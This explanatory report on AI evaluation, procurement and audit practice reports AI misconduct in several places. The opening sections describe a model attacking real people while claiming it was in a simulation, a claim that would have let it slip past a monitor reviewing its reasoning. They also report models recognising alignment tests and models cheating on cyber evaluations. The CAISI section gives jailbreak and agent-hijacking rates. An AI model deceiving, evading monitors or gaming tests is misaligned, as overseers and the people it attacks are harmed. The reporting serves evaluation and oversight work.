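The replays have their own weakness because they were simulations. A model that correctly said so perhaps had less reason to hold back. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this analysis because it recognised the simulation too often. Claude Opus 5.5, the seventh model, never attacked, but they suspect this was partly because it realised it might be in an alignment test.

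Anthropic is cautious about applying its replay results to the real world. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's output claims that it is in a simulation. They have the better argument for Mythos 5, because its output included much the same claim while it was attacking real people, which makes the claim a poor guide to whether it is in a simulation.

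The same false claim can defeat a security control. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. Those that block actions as they happen caught them reliably. But a monitor that reviews the model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. The model's misalignment would therefore have created a security gap for an organisation that relied on that monitor.

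### Boundary objects

Security staff used the transcripts of these incidents to find affected accounts and notify their owners, and alignment researchers used them as starting points for experiments. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer introduced the term "boundary objects" for things that different groups can share in this way. In a 1989 study of a zoology museum in Berkeley, California, they asked how scientists, amateur collectors and trappers had worked together although they wanted different things from the animals. Part of the answer was that collectors recorded on standard forms where and when they had caught each specimen. The trapper could be paid for the specimen, and the scientist could use it to study how species were distributed.

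Star and Griesemer called such a thing a boundary object. Each group can use it in its own way, but it remains recognisably the same. The incident transcripts fit this description well. AISI and Anthropic agreed on terms that let a few researchers from each read the unredacted versions, and they also arranged for METR to review them.

Red teaming fits less well because its practitioners use the same name for their work but often have no shared object to study, as the museum's contributors had in a specimen. A report that a red team "succeeded 40 times" is no use to a security assessor unless it describes the attacker's access, or to a safety evaluator unless it gives the number of attempts. A fairness auditor would also need results for each group. Trappers had to record details on the museum's forms that mattered only to the scientists, and red teams would similarly have to record details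 that only other fields need. FLARE-AI, the common form for reporting AI flaws, is one attempt to collect such details.

### A boundary drawn by intent

Lin and colleagues want to separate safety from security clearly, based on intent. On their definition, AI safety means avoiding unintended harm, and AI security means withstanding deliberate attacks. It is a safety failure if a chatbot gives a patient wrong medical advice because of gaps in its training data, and a security failure if someone uses a cleverly written prompt to make it produce malicious code.

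The boundary Lin and colleagues draw is useful for choosing tools, as their example of the checksum and the secret key shows. But it puts deliberate misuse under security. As part of their safety work, companies usually test whether a model would help someone make a weapon, and many of those tests would have to be reclassified as security work.

The 2026 incidents are harder to classify. Neither Anthropic nor AISI intended the attacks, which makes them safety failures. But the maintainer of the open-source project faced a deliberate attempt to insert malicious code, and it made no practical difference whether a person was behind it. Lin and colleagues recognise that one kind of failure can lead to the other, for example when an attacker exploits a model's biases to spread disinformation. In these incidents, the misaligned model carried out the attack itself, without an outside attacker.

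### Two institutes change their names

AISI was the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when the British government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

The United States followed in June 2025, when its AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a move away from censorship and regulation. CAISI would still arrange voluntary tests with companies, focusing on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

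Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*, published between the two changes, reported concern that a narrower idea of safety might leave out bias in AI decisions. Chris Sestito of the security company HiddenLayer told Axios he doubted the new names would matter much, because earlier efforts had been largely ineffective.

AISI's later work is broader than its new name suggests. It lists posts on cyberattacks and biology, but also on persuasion, on whether chatbots misinform voters, and on models that flatter their users. It funded 60 research projects on alignment. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) presents the institute's methods for testing alignment, which it has used to check whether models would sabotage safety research. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly tested the cyber abilities of an open model, Kimi K3, and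 found that it trailed the leading American closed models.

None of the titles on AISI's list is about discrimination between groups, but this was already true before the institute changed its name in February 2025. Titles are a crude measure, since a post on another subject could still discuss bias, but they suggest that the new name mostly confirmed an existing gap in the institute's work.

### Borrowed engineering terms

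Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue more broadly that AI companies and AI safety organisations took terms such as "safety", "safety case" and "red teaming" from engineering without the standards that made them meaningful. Khlaaf and Myers West call this "safety revisionism". They are mainly concerned with military AI, where an official might hear a familiar term and assume that a system meets the standards the term usually implies.

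In safety engineering, someone decides how much risk is acceptable before anyone tests the system. For example, engineers use four safety integrity levels to state how reliable a protective function must be. At the lowest level, the function may fail between 1% and 10% of the times it is needed. At the highest level, it may fail at most 0.01% of the time. Demonstrating that would take about 30,000 independent trials without a failure, by the rule of three.

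If Anthropic's reminder were a protective function, it would have failed in 10% of replays when it came last, which is right at the edge of the scale's lowest level. Three turns later it would have failed in 60%, far outside the scale. Nobody offered the reminder as a safety device, but an engineer using this scale would have known before the test which results were unacceptable.

Khlaaf and Myers West also object to who decides which risks are acceptable. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr thought that technical experts in a democracy should estimate risks and let society decide which ones to accept. AI companies do both under their own safety frameworks.

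A defender of the newer methods could reply that the old ones don't transfer easily. A safety integrity level applies to a particular function in a particular system, and a general-purpose model has no fixed list of functions. AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have worked together on how far existing security practices can help with AI, and in their 2025 post they write about "adapting" vulnerability disclosure. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that safety engineering can be usefully adapted to capability tests, but they deny that anyone can establish a model's safety in general. They want evaluators to assess a model in a specific use, or against a range of agreed thresholds.

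The July incidents support both sides to some extent. Isolation and live monitoring are old ideas, and either could have prevented much of the trouble. AISI says it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. Four days before the first unsanctioned action, AISI had published a post reporting that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A conventional hazard analysis would have covered what a model could do with the connection if it misbehaved, without requiring a theory of why it might.

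But an ordinary hazard analysis would not have shown that Mythos 5 could recognise possible harm and carry on. Researchers needed new methods to find that out, and there is still no agreed standard for judging the results. In a simulated version of its Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that the model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic wrote that uncertainty about the test made it hard to know how concerning the 30% figure was. A threshold agreed beforehand would at least establish whether 30% was a pass or a failure, though it would not remove that uncertainty.

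## Government procurement: what buyers accept as proof

A government official buying an AI system has to accept or reject it by a certain date, whereas a researcher who can't tell how worrying a 30% failure rate is can say so and plan another experiment. The official usually can't examine the model's inner workings and has little time for testing, so most of the evidence comes from documents the seller supplies.

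Unlike a researcher, a government buyer has a contract. If the seller's promises turn out to be false, the buyer can withhold payment, demand repairs or cancel. These remedies can make it reasonable to accept weaker evidence than a researcher would, as long as somebody would notice the broken promise in time and money could make up for the damage.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells US federal agencies what to ask for, mainly in memos. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law-journal article, calls these memos "intermediate instruments" because they turn general principles into procedures. M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), covers how agencies use AI. M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), covers how they buy it. OMB issued both in April 2025 and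 added a memo on bias, M-26-04, in December.

### What every vendor must supply

OMB's memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), implements the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order sets two principles for the language models that agencies buy. Truth-seeking means that a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Ideological neutrality means that a model should not distort its answers to favour a doctrine, and that developers should not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

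Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for four items:

- an acceptable use policy, which describes appropriate and inappropriate uses
- a model, system or data card, which often summarises training, known risks and benchmark scores
- resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the two principles, which can be a general inbox

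None of these has to include a bias test, so a vendor could supply all four without anyone having measured whether its model favours a political party.

For agencies that want more evidence, OMB suggests requesting the results and methods of the vendor's own bias evaluations, scores on ambiguous and straightforward questions, and an account of any red teaming for bias. Agencies can also ask whether the developer changed the model to comply with another country's rules. But many agencies buy through resellers, and OMB acknowledges that a reseller can pass on only what the developer is willing to share.

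OMB advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. This limits bias testing only slightly, because a tester can learn a lot by sending the model questions. It would limit a search for behaviour that the model shows only outside tests more.

The memo's main enforcement tool is payment. Agencies should state in the contract that the memo's requirements are "material to eligibility and payment", which helps them cancel the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Materiality also matters under the False Claims Act, an American law that can make a contractor pay three times the government's losses if it knowingly lies about something material to payment. Vendors therefore have good reason to promise only what they can show, and to keep their promises vague, which is safer for them but less useful to the buyer.

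### Two meanings of bias

One test that OMB mentions uses pairs of prompts. A tester might ask a model for a speech supporting one party's tax plan, then for one supporting the other party's. If the model repeatedly writes the first and refuses the second, it is probably not neutral.

This kind of bias differs from disparate impact, which concerns unequal outcomes for groups of people. The assistant in the invented agency example could treat every party's tax plan alike and still recommend members of one ethnic group at 0.70 times the rate of another, or it could have a perfect impact ratio and still write speeches for only one party.

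The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a May letter to its contracting officers, requires vendors in a single clause to test for "ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias", using prompt pairs where feasible. A demographic prompt pair could be the same CV under two different names, which would show whether the assistant treats similar applicants differently.

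A test using paired CVs would not necessarily explain or even detect an unequal outcome. If the ratio of selection rates was 0.70 only because more of the second group had applied to the smaller, more selective course, the system would treat both CVs in each pair the same. The vendor could then truthfully tell an agency that it had found no demographic bias, even though the agency's auditors had found a disparity.

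It is also unclear whether a vendor that found demographic bias would have to fix it. The clause requires vendors to fix bias "inconsistent with this clause", but its definition of neutrality covers only parties, ideologies and viewpoints, so a vendor could argue that a gap between ethnic groups does not breach the clause. Elsewhere in the letter, the department defines algorithmic bias more broadly, as systematic prejudice or unfairness in outcomes, and refers to the government's duty to serve all citizens equitably.

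The clause sets no pass mark and does not make clear who designs the test. It requires vendors to use "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites". A contractor that chooses the questions can choose ones its model answers well, so a buyer needs to settle who chooses them before relying on the results.

The remedies are clearer. If the department finds a material failure, it can give the vendor a deadline to fix the problem without charge. After that it can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the vendor's past-performance evaluation or end the contract. Vendors must check every year that they still comply. The letter exempts the contracts under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories, because the policy is hard to apply to research.

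Other agencies have written their own terms. The housing department, HUD (2026), issued separate clauses on high-impact AI, transparency, privacy and dependence on a single vendor. *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (Subject to Inquiry, 2026) describes a tougher proposal from the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the government. The clause would let the government test a system for bias, truthfulness and safety at any time without revealing its test methods, and cancel the contract for cause if the vendor failed to meet the Unbiased AI Principles.

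A vendor would find it harder to train a model to pass a secret test, but a vendor that failed one could not check whether the grading was wrong or the sample too small. A security assessor who reports a flaw normally has to let the owner reproduce it, but the GSA proposal would not require the government to do the same.

### Testing high-impact uses

The rules on unequal outcomes are mostly in M-25-21. It defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. This applies even if a human approves each decision.

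If the invented agency were federal, its assistant would probably be high-impact as long as caseworkers relied on its recommendations, because those recommendations affect who gets into a training programme. But the agency could decide that the recommendations were only a minor factor, and therefore that the assistant was not high-impact. Employers in New York have much the same discretion over whether the city's bias-audit law covers them. The federal rule is somewhat stricter, because an agency that makes this decision about a use OMB presumes to be high-impact must document it and publish a summary.

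Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world results. An agency without access to the model can query the service and observe the outputs, or give the vendor test data and get the results back. Querying the service gives better evidence, because a vendor that runs the test itself could select or misreport results.

The agency must also write an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose and benefits, the quality of its data, and possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, including unlawful discrimination. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named person must sign to accept the risk. OMB sets no maximum for the disparity or error rate that this person may accept.

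Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor it and, where appropriate, let people affected by its decisions appeal. Monitoring could reveal a bias that appears only in live cases, as one did in Amsterdam's welfare pilot.

An agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not meet a requirement, unless its chief AI officer waives that requirement after concluding in writing that meeting it would increase overall risks or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. Small, temporary pilots are exempt from the minimum practices, though agencies should still apply them where practicable. The Federation of American Scientists says the memo's flexible approach makes consistent implementation harder because each agency has to build much of the process itself.

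M-25-22 is meant to keep purchasing in line with these requirements. It also covers changes a vendor may make to a product after the agency has tested it. M-26-04 cites it in advising agencies to consider requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds AI features. The Energy Department requires advance written notice of material changes that are reasonably likely to affect a model's accuracy, neutrality or safety. Without such notice, an agency may be relying on test results for a model it no longer uses.

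### Outside review in Canada

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, bases its requirements on how a system will be used. A federal department must answer a questionnaire about the decision, the data and the people affected before it lets software make or support administrative decisions. The score places the system in one of four impact levels, and higher levels have stricter requirements.

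From the second level upwards, the department must have the system peer-reviewed and publish the review or a summary in plain language. The reviewer can come from a university, a non-profit organisation, a specialist company or the government itself. The directive therefore does not guarantee an outside reviewer, but it makes involving one much easier than M-25-21 does.

When a Canadian department uses proprietary software for these decisions, the government must keep the right to access and test it for purposes such as an audit or investigation. OMB's bias memo, by contrast, tells American agencies to avoid demanding the most sensitive technical data. Canadian officials may rarely use their right of access, but an investigator who suspects that a vendor's documents are wrong can check.

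The Canadian system still depends on honest answers, because each department fills in the questionnaire about its own project. It is designed for decisions about individuals, so it does not require evidence about catastrophic risks either.

### FedRAMP and the security checklist

American buyers have an older and much more detailed process for security. FedRAMP, the government's approval scheme for cloud services, began in 2011 to save agencies from repeating each other's assessments. A vendor goes through it once, and other agencies can reuse the evidence.

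FedRAMP takes its controls from a catalogue published by the standards institute NIST. The number of controls a service must meet depends on how much damage a breach could do, and at the moderate level it is 323. The vendor hires an accredited assessor to check that the controls are in place and work. An agency official then reviews the documentation and decides whether to authorise the service. After authorisation, the vendor must keep scanning for vulnerabilities, report the results regularly and be reassessed every year.

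This puts the burden of proof on the seller. An agency can refuse a service that lacks required controls without anyone having to demonstrate an attack. The buyer also gets the accredited assessor's findings rather than only the vendor's claims, although the vendor pays for the assessment and so has some influence over who does it.

AI companies have put pressure on FedRAMP's authorization process, which could take a year or more. In March 2025 FedRAMP announced a redesign called 20x, which aims to replace much of the written documentation with automated checks. These can show whether a setting is correct today, whereas a document may describe how it was several months ago. In August 2025 FedRAMP also began prioritizing AI chat services intended for regular use by federal workers, and asked them for features such as central control of accounts and separation of government data.

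Neither change makes FedRAMP authorisation good evidence that an assistant would resist the CV trick. The authorisation covers a cloud service, but the vulnerability depends on how someone connected a model to the agency's records. Besides FedRAMP authorisation, the Department of Energy requires vendors to protect AI systems against adversarial manipulation, and the systems must be tested for security vulnerabilities before use. A capable tester would have a fair chance of finding the CV trick.

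### The missing question about catastrophe

None of these rules requires a vendor to show that its model lacks dangerous capabilities. M-25-21's minimum practices include no such test, and M-26-04 is about truthfulness and neutrality. A buyer may still receive results from tests of weapons-related capabilities, because some developers include them in the model card, but a card without them would also satisfy OMB. The rules exempt national security systems, which have their own policies.

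There is a reasonable case for leaving out the question of whether a model could help someone make a weapon. If the model is already on sale to the public, an agency that buys it for office work adds very little to that risk. Contracting officers also have no special ability to judge a virology test, and the usual remedies, such as withholding payment, work badly because they can't undo a catastrophe.

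The argument is weaker for agents that act inside government systems, because the danger depends partly on what the agency connects to the model, as the 2026 testing incidents showed. An agency that gives an agent control over critical infrastructure should want evidence about what the agent would do with that control, even if the same model is harmless as a chatbot. M-25-21 covers some of this through its rules on safety, human oversight and fail-safes, but it does not require tests of whether a model would deceive its operators or evade their controls.

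Federal buyers could also get information that other customers can't. A company might refuse to give a university its full test results but supply them to keep a large government contract. If the results were a condition of payment, the company would face legal consequences for knowingly falsifying them.

### The DeepSeek report

A government evaluation can cover several of these concerns at once, leaving the reader to separate them. In September 2025, CAISI, the American government's AI testing body, published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

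CAISI found that the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as those running on American models to follow malicious instructions that drew them away from the user's task. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

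The agency in the invented example would care most about the malicious instructions, because the CV trick is this kind of attack. But it could not decide from "12 times as likely" alone. DeepSeek's rate would be 6% if the American rate were 0.5%, and 60% if it were 5%. Whether either rate is acceptable depends on what the assistant can access and how many attempts an attacker gets.

The jailbreaking result matters more to an organisation whose own users might misuse the model. It may also partly reflect differences between the products, not just the models. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models and run them without the company's filters, whereas customers normally reach GPT-5 and Opus 4 through services that their developers control. A buyer that added its own filters to DeepSeek might get a much lower rate than 94%.

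The political narratives raise the kind of concern that M-26-04 would cover a few months later. They could be a reason to reject the model for a chatbot that explains foreign policy to the public, but they matter little for a tool that sorts spare parts. OMB makes a similar distinction in a footnote, noting that truth-seeking will probably matter more than ideological neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

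The cyber tasks show most clearly why a single ranking can mislead. CAISI presented DeepSeek's lower score on them as a performance weakness, which could lead a buyer to reject the model. In a lab safety framework, the same score would be reassuring because it suggests that the model would be less useful to an attacker.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick concluded more broadly that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and shortsighted. The evaluation supports serious doubts about these DeepSeek models for many government uses, but it shows little about foreign AI in general because every foreign model in the comparison came from DeepSeek.

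### Anthropic's restrictions as a security risk

In early 2026 the Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War, was using Claude under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded in February that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses". The company refused, and on 3 March he determined that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk. The department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

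The evidence came largely from a memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. It cited Anthropic's refusal, the company's ability to alter Claude's restrictions and weights, and a dispute about a military operation. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in the operation, and Michael said this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding.

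None of these points demonstrates that Anthropic could interfere with a model the Pentagon was using, which a security assessor would want to know. According to Mondaq's *The Orwell Card*, Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not access, change or shut down Claude once the model was inside the government's secure systems. The government's lawyer knew of no evidence to the contrary. The day after signing the designation, Michael also wrote to Anthropic's chief executive about their continuing contract negotiations, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that the company was an unacceptable threat.

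Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge him in two courts. They reached opposite results:

| Question | California court, August 2026 | Appeals majority, September 2026 | Appeals dissent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which law applied? | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | The same 2018 law |
| What makes a supplier a risk? | A narrower definition than in the 2018 law | Being able to restrict how a product works, whatever the motive | Deliberate subversion by deceptive means |
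| Why did the Pentagon act? | To retaliate against Anthropic | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term | The dissent focused on the definition |
| Did the evidence justify the designation? | No | Yes | No, because openly enforcing contract restrictions is not subversion |

In California, Judge Rita Lin repeatedly asked for evidence of the technical threat. At a hearing in July, she said the record had in some ways "gotten worse for the government", MeriTalk reported. In August, she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could choose another AI supplier, but the designation also restricted other contractors' use of Claude.

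The majority on the appeals court in Washington, D.C., needed less evidence, and no proof of a secret switch, because it defined the threat differently. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and these restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing work for government users.

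The court also addressed the evidence about secure systems. Even if Anthropic can't access or change a deployed copy, it decides how the next version behaves, and the court said the Pentagon could not use models that "remain trapped in amber". This amounts to a new threat model in which the supplier is the attacker, the training process gives it access, and the harm is a refusal during a military operation.

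The same training counts as a safeguard in a company's safety case, where the adversary is a user who wants help with something terrible. The more reliably Claude refuses, the stronger the safety case. Under the majority's reading, that reliability also gives the Pentagon evidence that Anthropic can deny the military a function it wants. More testing can't resolve this conflict, because both sides agree that the restrictions work.

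The admission about training does little to distinguish Anthropic from its competitors, since other leading developers also train their models to refuse some requests. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas raised concerns that Claude was unpredictable and opaque, but Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) points out that opacity is not unique to Anthropic's models. Anthropic stood out because it refused to accept the Pentagon's terms. The government's lawyer came close to saying this when she suggested that the main issue was trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

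The majority could reply that the law doesn't require Anthropic to be riskier than its rivals. A military customer has good reason to avoid a supplier that may object to a mission halfway through. The judges asked whether the department had enough support for its conclusion, and didn't decide for themselves whether Claude was dangerous. They gave the department extra deference because the subject was national security. A researcher applying that standard would accept many claims that still needed proof.

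The court also deferred on possible alternatives. The law allows an exclusion only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority accepted excluding Claude entirely because examining every possible use would have caused delay, expense and uncertainty. The court did not require an analysis of whether the Pentagon could keep Claude for office work while excluding it from weapons systems, though an engineer might have asked for one.

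Anthropic also had to answer the department's evidence after the decision, because it received the supporting material on 19 March, more than two weeks later. Hegseth declined to reconsider in June. The court held that any error over notice was harmless because Anthropic had later made its case and failed. That reasoning depends on officials weighing new evidence the same way after announcing a decision as they would have before.

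Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" alongside the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that Congress meant hidden, hostile acts. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic, adopts her view and warns that the ruling could turn a protection against foreign espionage into a way to coerce contractors. Henderson's reading fits better with how security assessors use a threat model, because it separates an attacker from a supplier that states its restrictions openly, while the majority's is closer to the buyer's practical worry that the system won't work when needed.

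The two rulings are compatible because they concern different laws. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. Her ruling set aside one designation but left the one under the 2018 law in place.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a narrower threat. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing. He based this on three major cases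 since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings favouring the executive branch.

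## Who is allowed to judge the evidence

The two courts that heard Anthropic's challenges to the Pentagon applied different laws and asked for different evidence. The outcome of a bias audit, an exploit or a safety case also depends on who rules on it, and the three fields leave that to very different people:

| Judge | Who chooses and pays | Access | Can an outsider repeat the check? | After a bad finding |
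| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Fairness:** court | The state provides the judge, and each side pays its own experts | Can order an employer to hand over records | Partly, because rulings are public but the data often isn't | An order to change the practice, often with back pay |
| **Fairness:** New York City's regulator | The law names it and taxpayers pay | Published audits, and more if it investigates | Yes, for whatever the employer posted | A fine |
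| **Fairness:** hired bias auditor | The employer or the tool's vendor | Data that the employer and vendor supply | Only the arithmetic | The employer must publish the result to keep using the tool, but need not fix it |
| **Security:** accredited assessor | The seller | Settings, documents and staff | Other agencies can reuse the evidence, but the public usually can't | An agency can refuse the product |
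| **Security:** software maintainer | Nobody, because the maintainer runs the project | All the code | Yes, with the software and the exploit | Usually a fix |
| **Catastrophic risk:** developer | The company itself | Everything | No | Whatever the company's own framework provides |
| **Catastrophic risk:** invited reviewer | The company chooses, and payment varies | What the company agrees to show | Rarely | Criticism, and sometimes a revised argument |
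| **Catastrophic risk:** government institute | Taxpayers pay, but the company usually has to agree | Often early versions of models | Mainly for models that anyone can download | Advice or a report |

Who judges the evidence matters least when anyone can repeat the check. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in announcing that its model had broken HAWK-256, but anyone could check the attack with NIST's software. If a maintainer denies a flaw, the finder can publish the exploit for others to run.

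A security checklist can't be verified by rerunning an exploit, so the assessor's independence matters more. Under FedRAMP, sellers pay their assessors but can hire only accredited ones. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the city's bias-audit law, keeps no list of approved auditors, and anyone who meets the city's definition of independence can do an audit.

### New York's definition of an independent auditor

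The City of New York's rules for Local Law 144 define an independent auditor as a person or group "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment" on every issue within the scope of the audit. They exclude:

- anyone who is or was involved in using, developing or distributing the tool
- anyone who, at any point during the audit, has an employment relationship with the vendor or with an employer that wants to use the tool
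- anyone who, at any point during the audit, has a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in such an employer or vendor.

The exclusions for employment and financial interests apply only during the audit. A vendor's employee who never worked on the tool could audit it right after resigning, and an auditor could take a job with the client right after signing the report. The audit fee evidently doesn't count as a financial interest, since employers and vendors pay for the audits. The law also requires an employer to post only its most recent audit, so an employer that disliked one auditor's numbers could hire a second auditor and publish the new numbers instead.

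Auditors also have a lot of freedom over what to examine. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't specify whether an audit should cover the tool alone, the whole hiring decision or some part of it. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), practising auditors describe writing their own criteria from the text of the law and their experience of testing systems.

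The choice of data alone can decide the result. Suppose the same number of men and women apply to an employer every quarter. The tool selects 50% of the men each quarter, and 35%, 37%, 41% and 43% of the women in successive quarters. Over the year, the women's rate is 39% and the impact ratio is 0.78. An auditor who uses only the last two quarters gets 42% and a ratio of 0.84, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. The city does not specify which period to use. It says the audit should explain any limit on the data, but an auditor who said they had used the most recent six months would sound reasonable.

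### Auditors who also sell advice

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners working under the law between July 2023 and January 2024. The interviewees disagreed about what an auditor was. Some prepared companies for an audit, some conducted the audit, some advised on fixing the problems it found, and some certified that another firm had conducted the audit properly. Several did more than one of these.

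Financial auditors face much tighter limits. Two interviewees mentioned the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an American law that bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. In New York, two others said that broader consulting was more lucrative than audits. An auditor who hopes to sell advice to a client has a reason not to upset that client. Many interviewees audited companies they already had a relationship with.

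However, working closely with a client can improve an audit. One auditor had to help clients improve their data before a good audit was possible. Strict separation could leave an auditor with no conflict of interest but with data too poor for a good audit. Some employers did early audits in-house on the grounds that another department counted as independent. Those audits are harder to defend because they appear to break the city's rules, which exclude anyone who works for the employer.

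The law requires the employer to get an audit, but the vendor often holds the data that even a fully independent auditor needs. Interviewees described vendors who would not release data and non-disclosure agreements that blocked access to it. One interviewee called the vendor "our only adversarial or third party". Some clients also shared data reluctantly until early results showed a problem, then gave full access, perhaps hoping that more data would make the problem go away.

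One interviewee said that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Others said that auditors and clients guessed applicants' race and sex, which the city forbids. Auditors often inferred both from names, and one client with no data on gender assumed that half its applicants were women. If the client also assumed that half of the selected applicants were women, the impact ratio would be exactly 1, regardless of whom the tool had selected.

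These accounts are anonymous, and the interviewees may not be typical. Groves and colleagues sent 42 invitations, and some auditors with published reports declined. Some of the researchers had commented publicly on the city's draft rules, so they were not neutral about the law. But most interviewees earned money from these audits and had little reason to exaggerate how easy it would be to manipulate one.

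### One problem or seventeen

When auditors have this much freedom, somebody needs to check their work. In New York, the city department is supposed to do that. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's performance. The Comptroller called enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

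Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city department found one case of non-compliance in the published bias audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same set. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and whether the employer had posted the results properly. The city's investigators had not used their formal workbook for such reviews or sought the help available from the city's technology office.

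The Comptroller counted 17 potential violations, and one company can have several, so the count doesn't show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. But the sample probably understates the wider problem, because it came from lists of companies that had published an audit. Those lists would leave out an employer that ignored the law altogether.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find other violations. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Someone on the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that was allegedly breaking the law. The department also asks for the name and type of the tool. An applicant is unlikely to know these unless the employer has disclosed them, so the employers that disclose nothing are the hardest to complain about.

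The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted one. It promised better complaint handling, more technical help and closer reviews of bias audits. But it declined to investigate why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found, though it may still look into some of them.

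So the gap between one problem and 17 may never close. The Comptroller can criticise the department but cannot fine the employers. The department can fine them, but it has not agreed to look at every case. Timko and Schmidt's firm and DLA Piper both sell help with this law, so they benefit if employers expect stricter enforcement. The department's refusals are a reason to doubt that enforcement will become much stricter.

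### Four levels of assurance for AI companies

Companies that build the most capable models have even more control over their judges than New York's employers do. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a system of outside audits for them. It would cover developers of general-purpose models no more than a year behind the best available. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves:

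| Level | How the auditor works | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses a particular system | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
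| AAL-3 | Takes less for granted and examines a wider range of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
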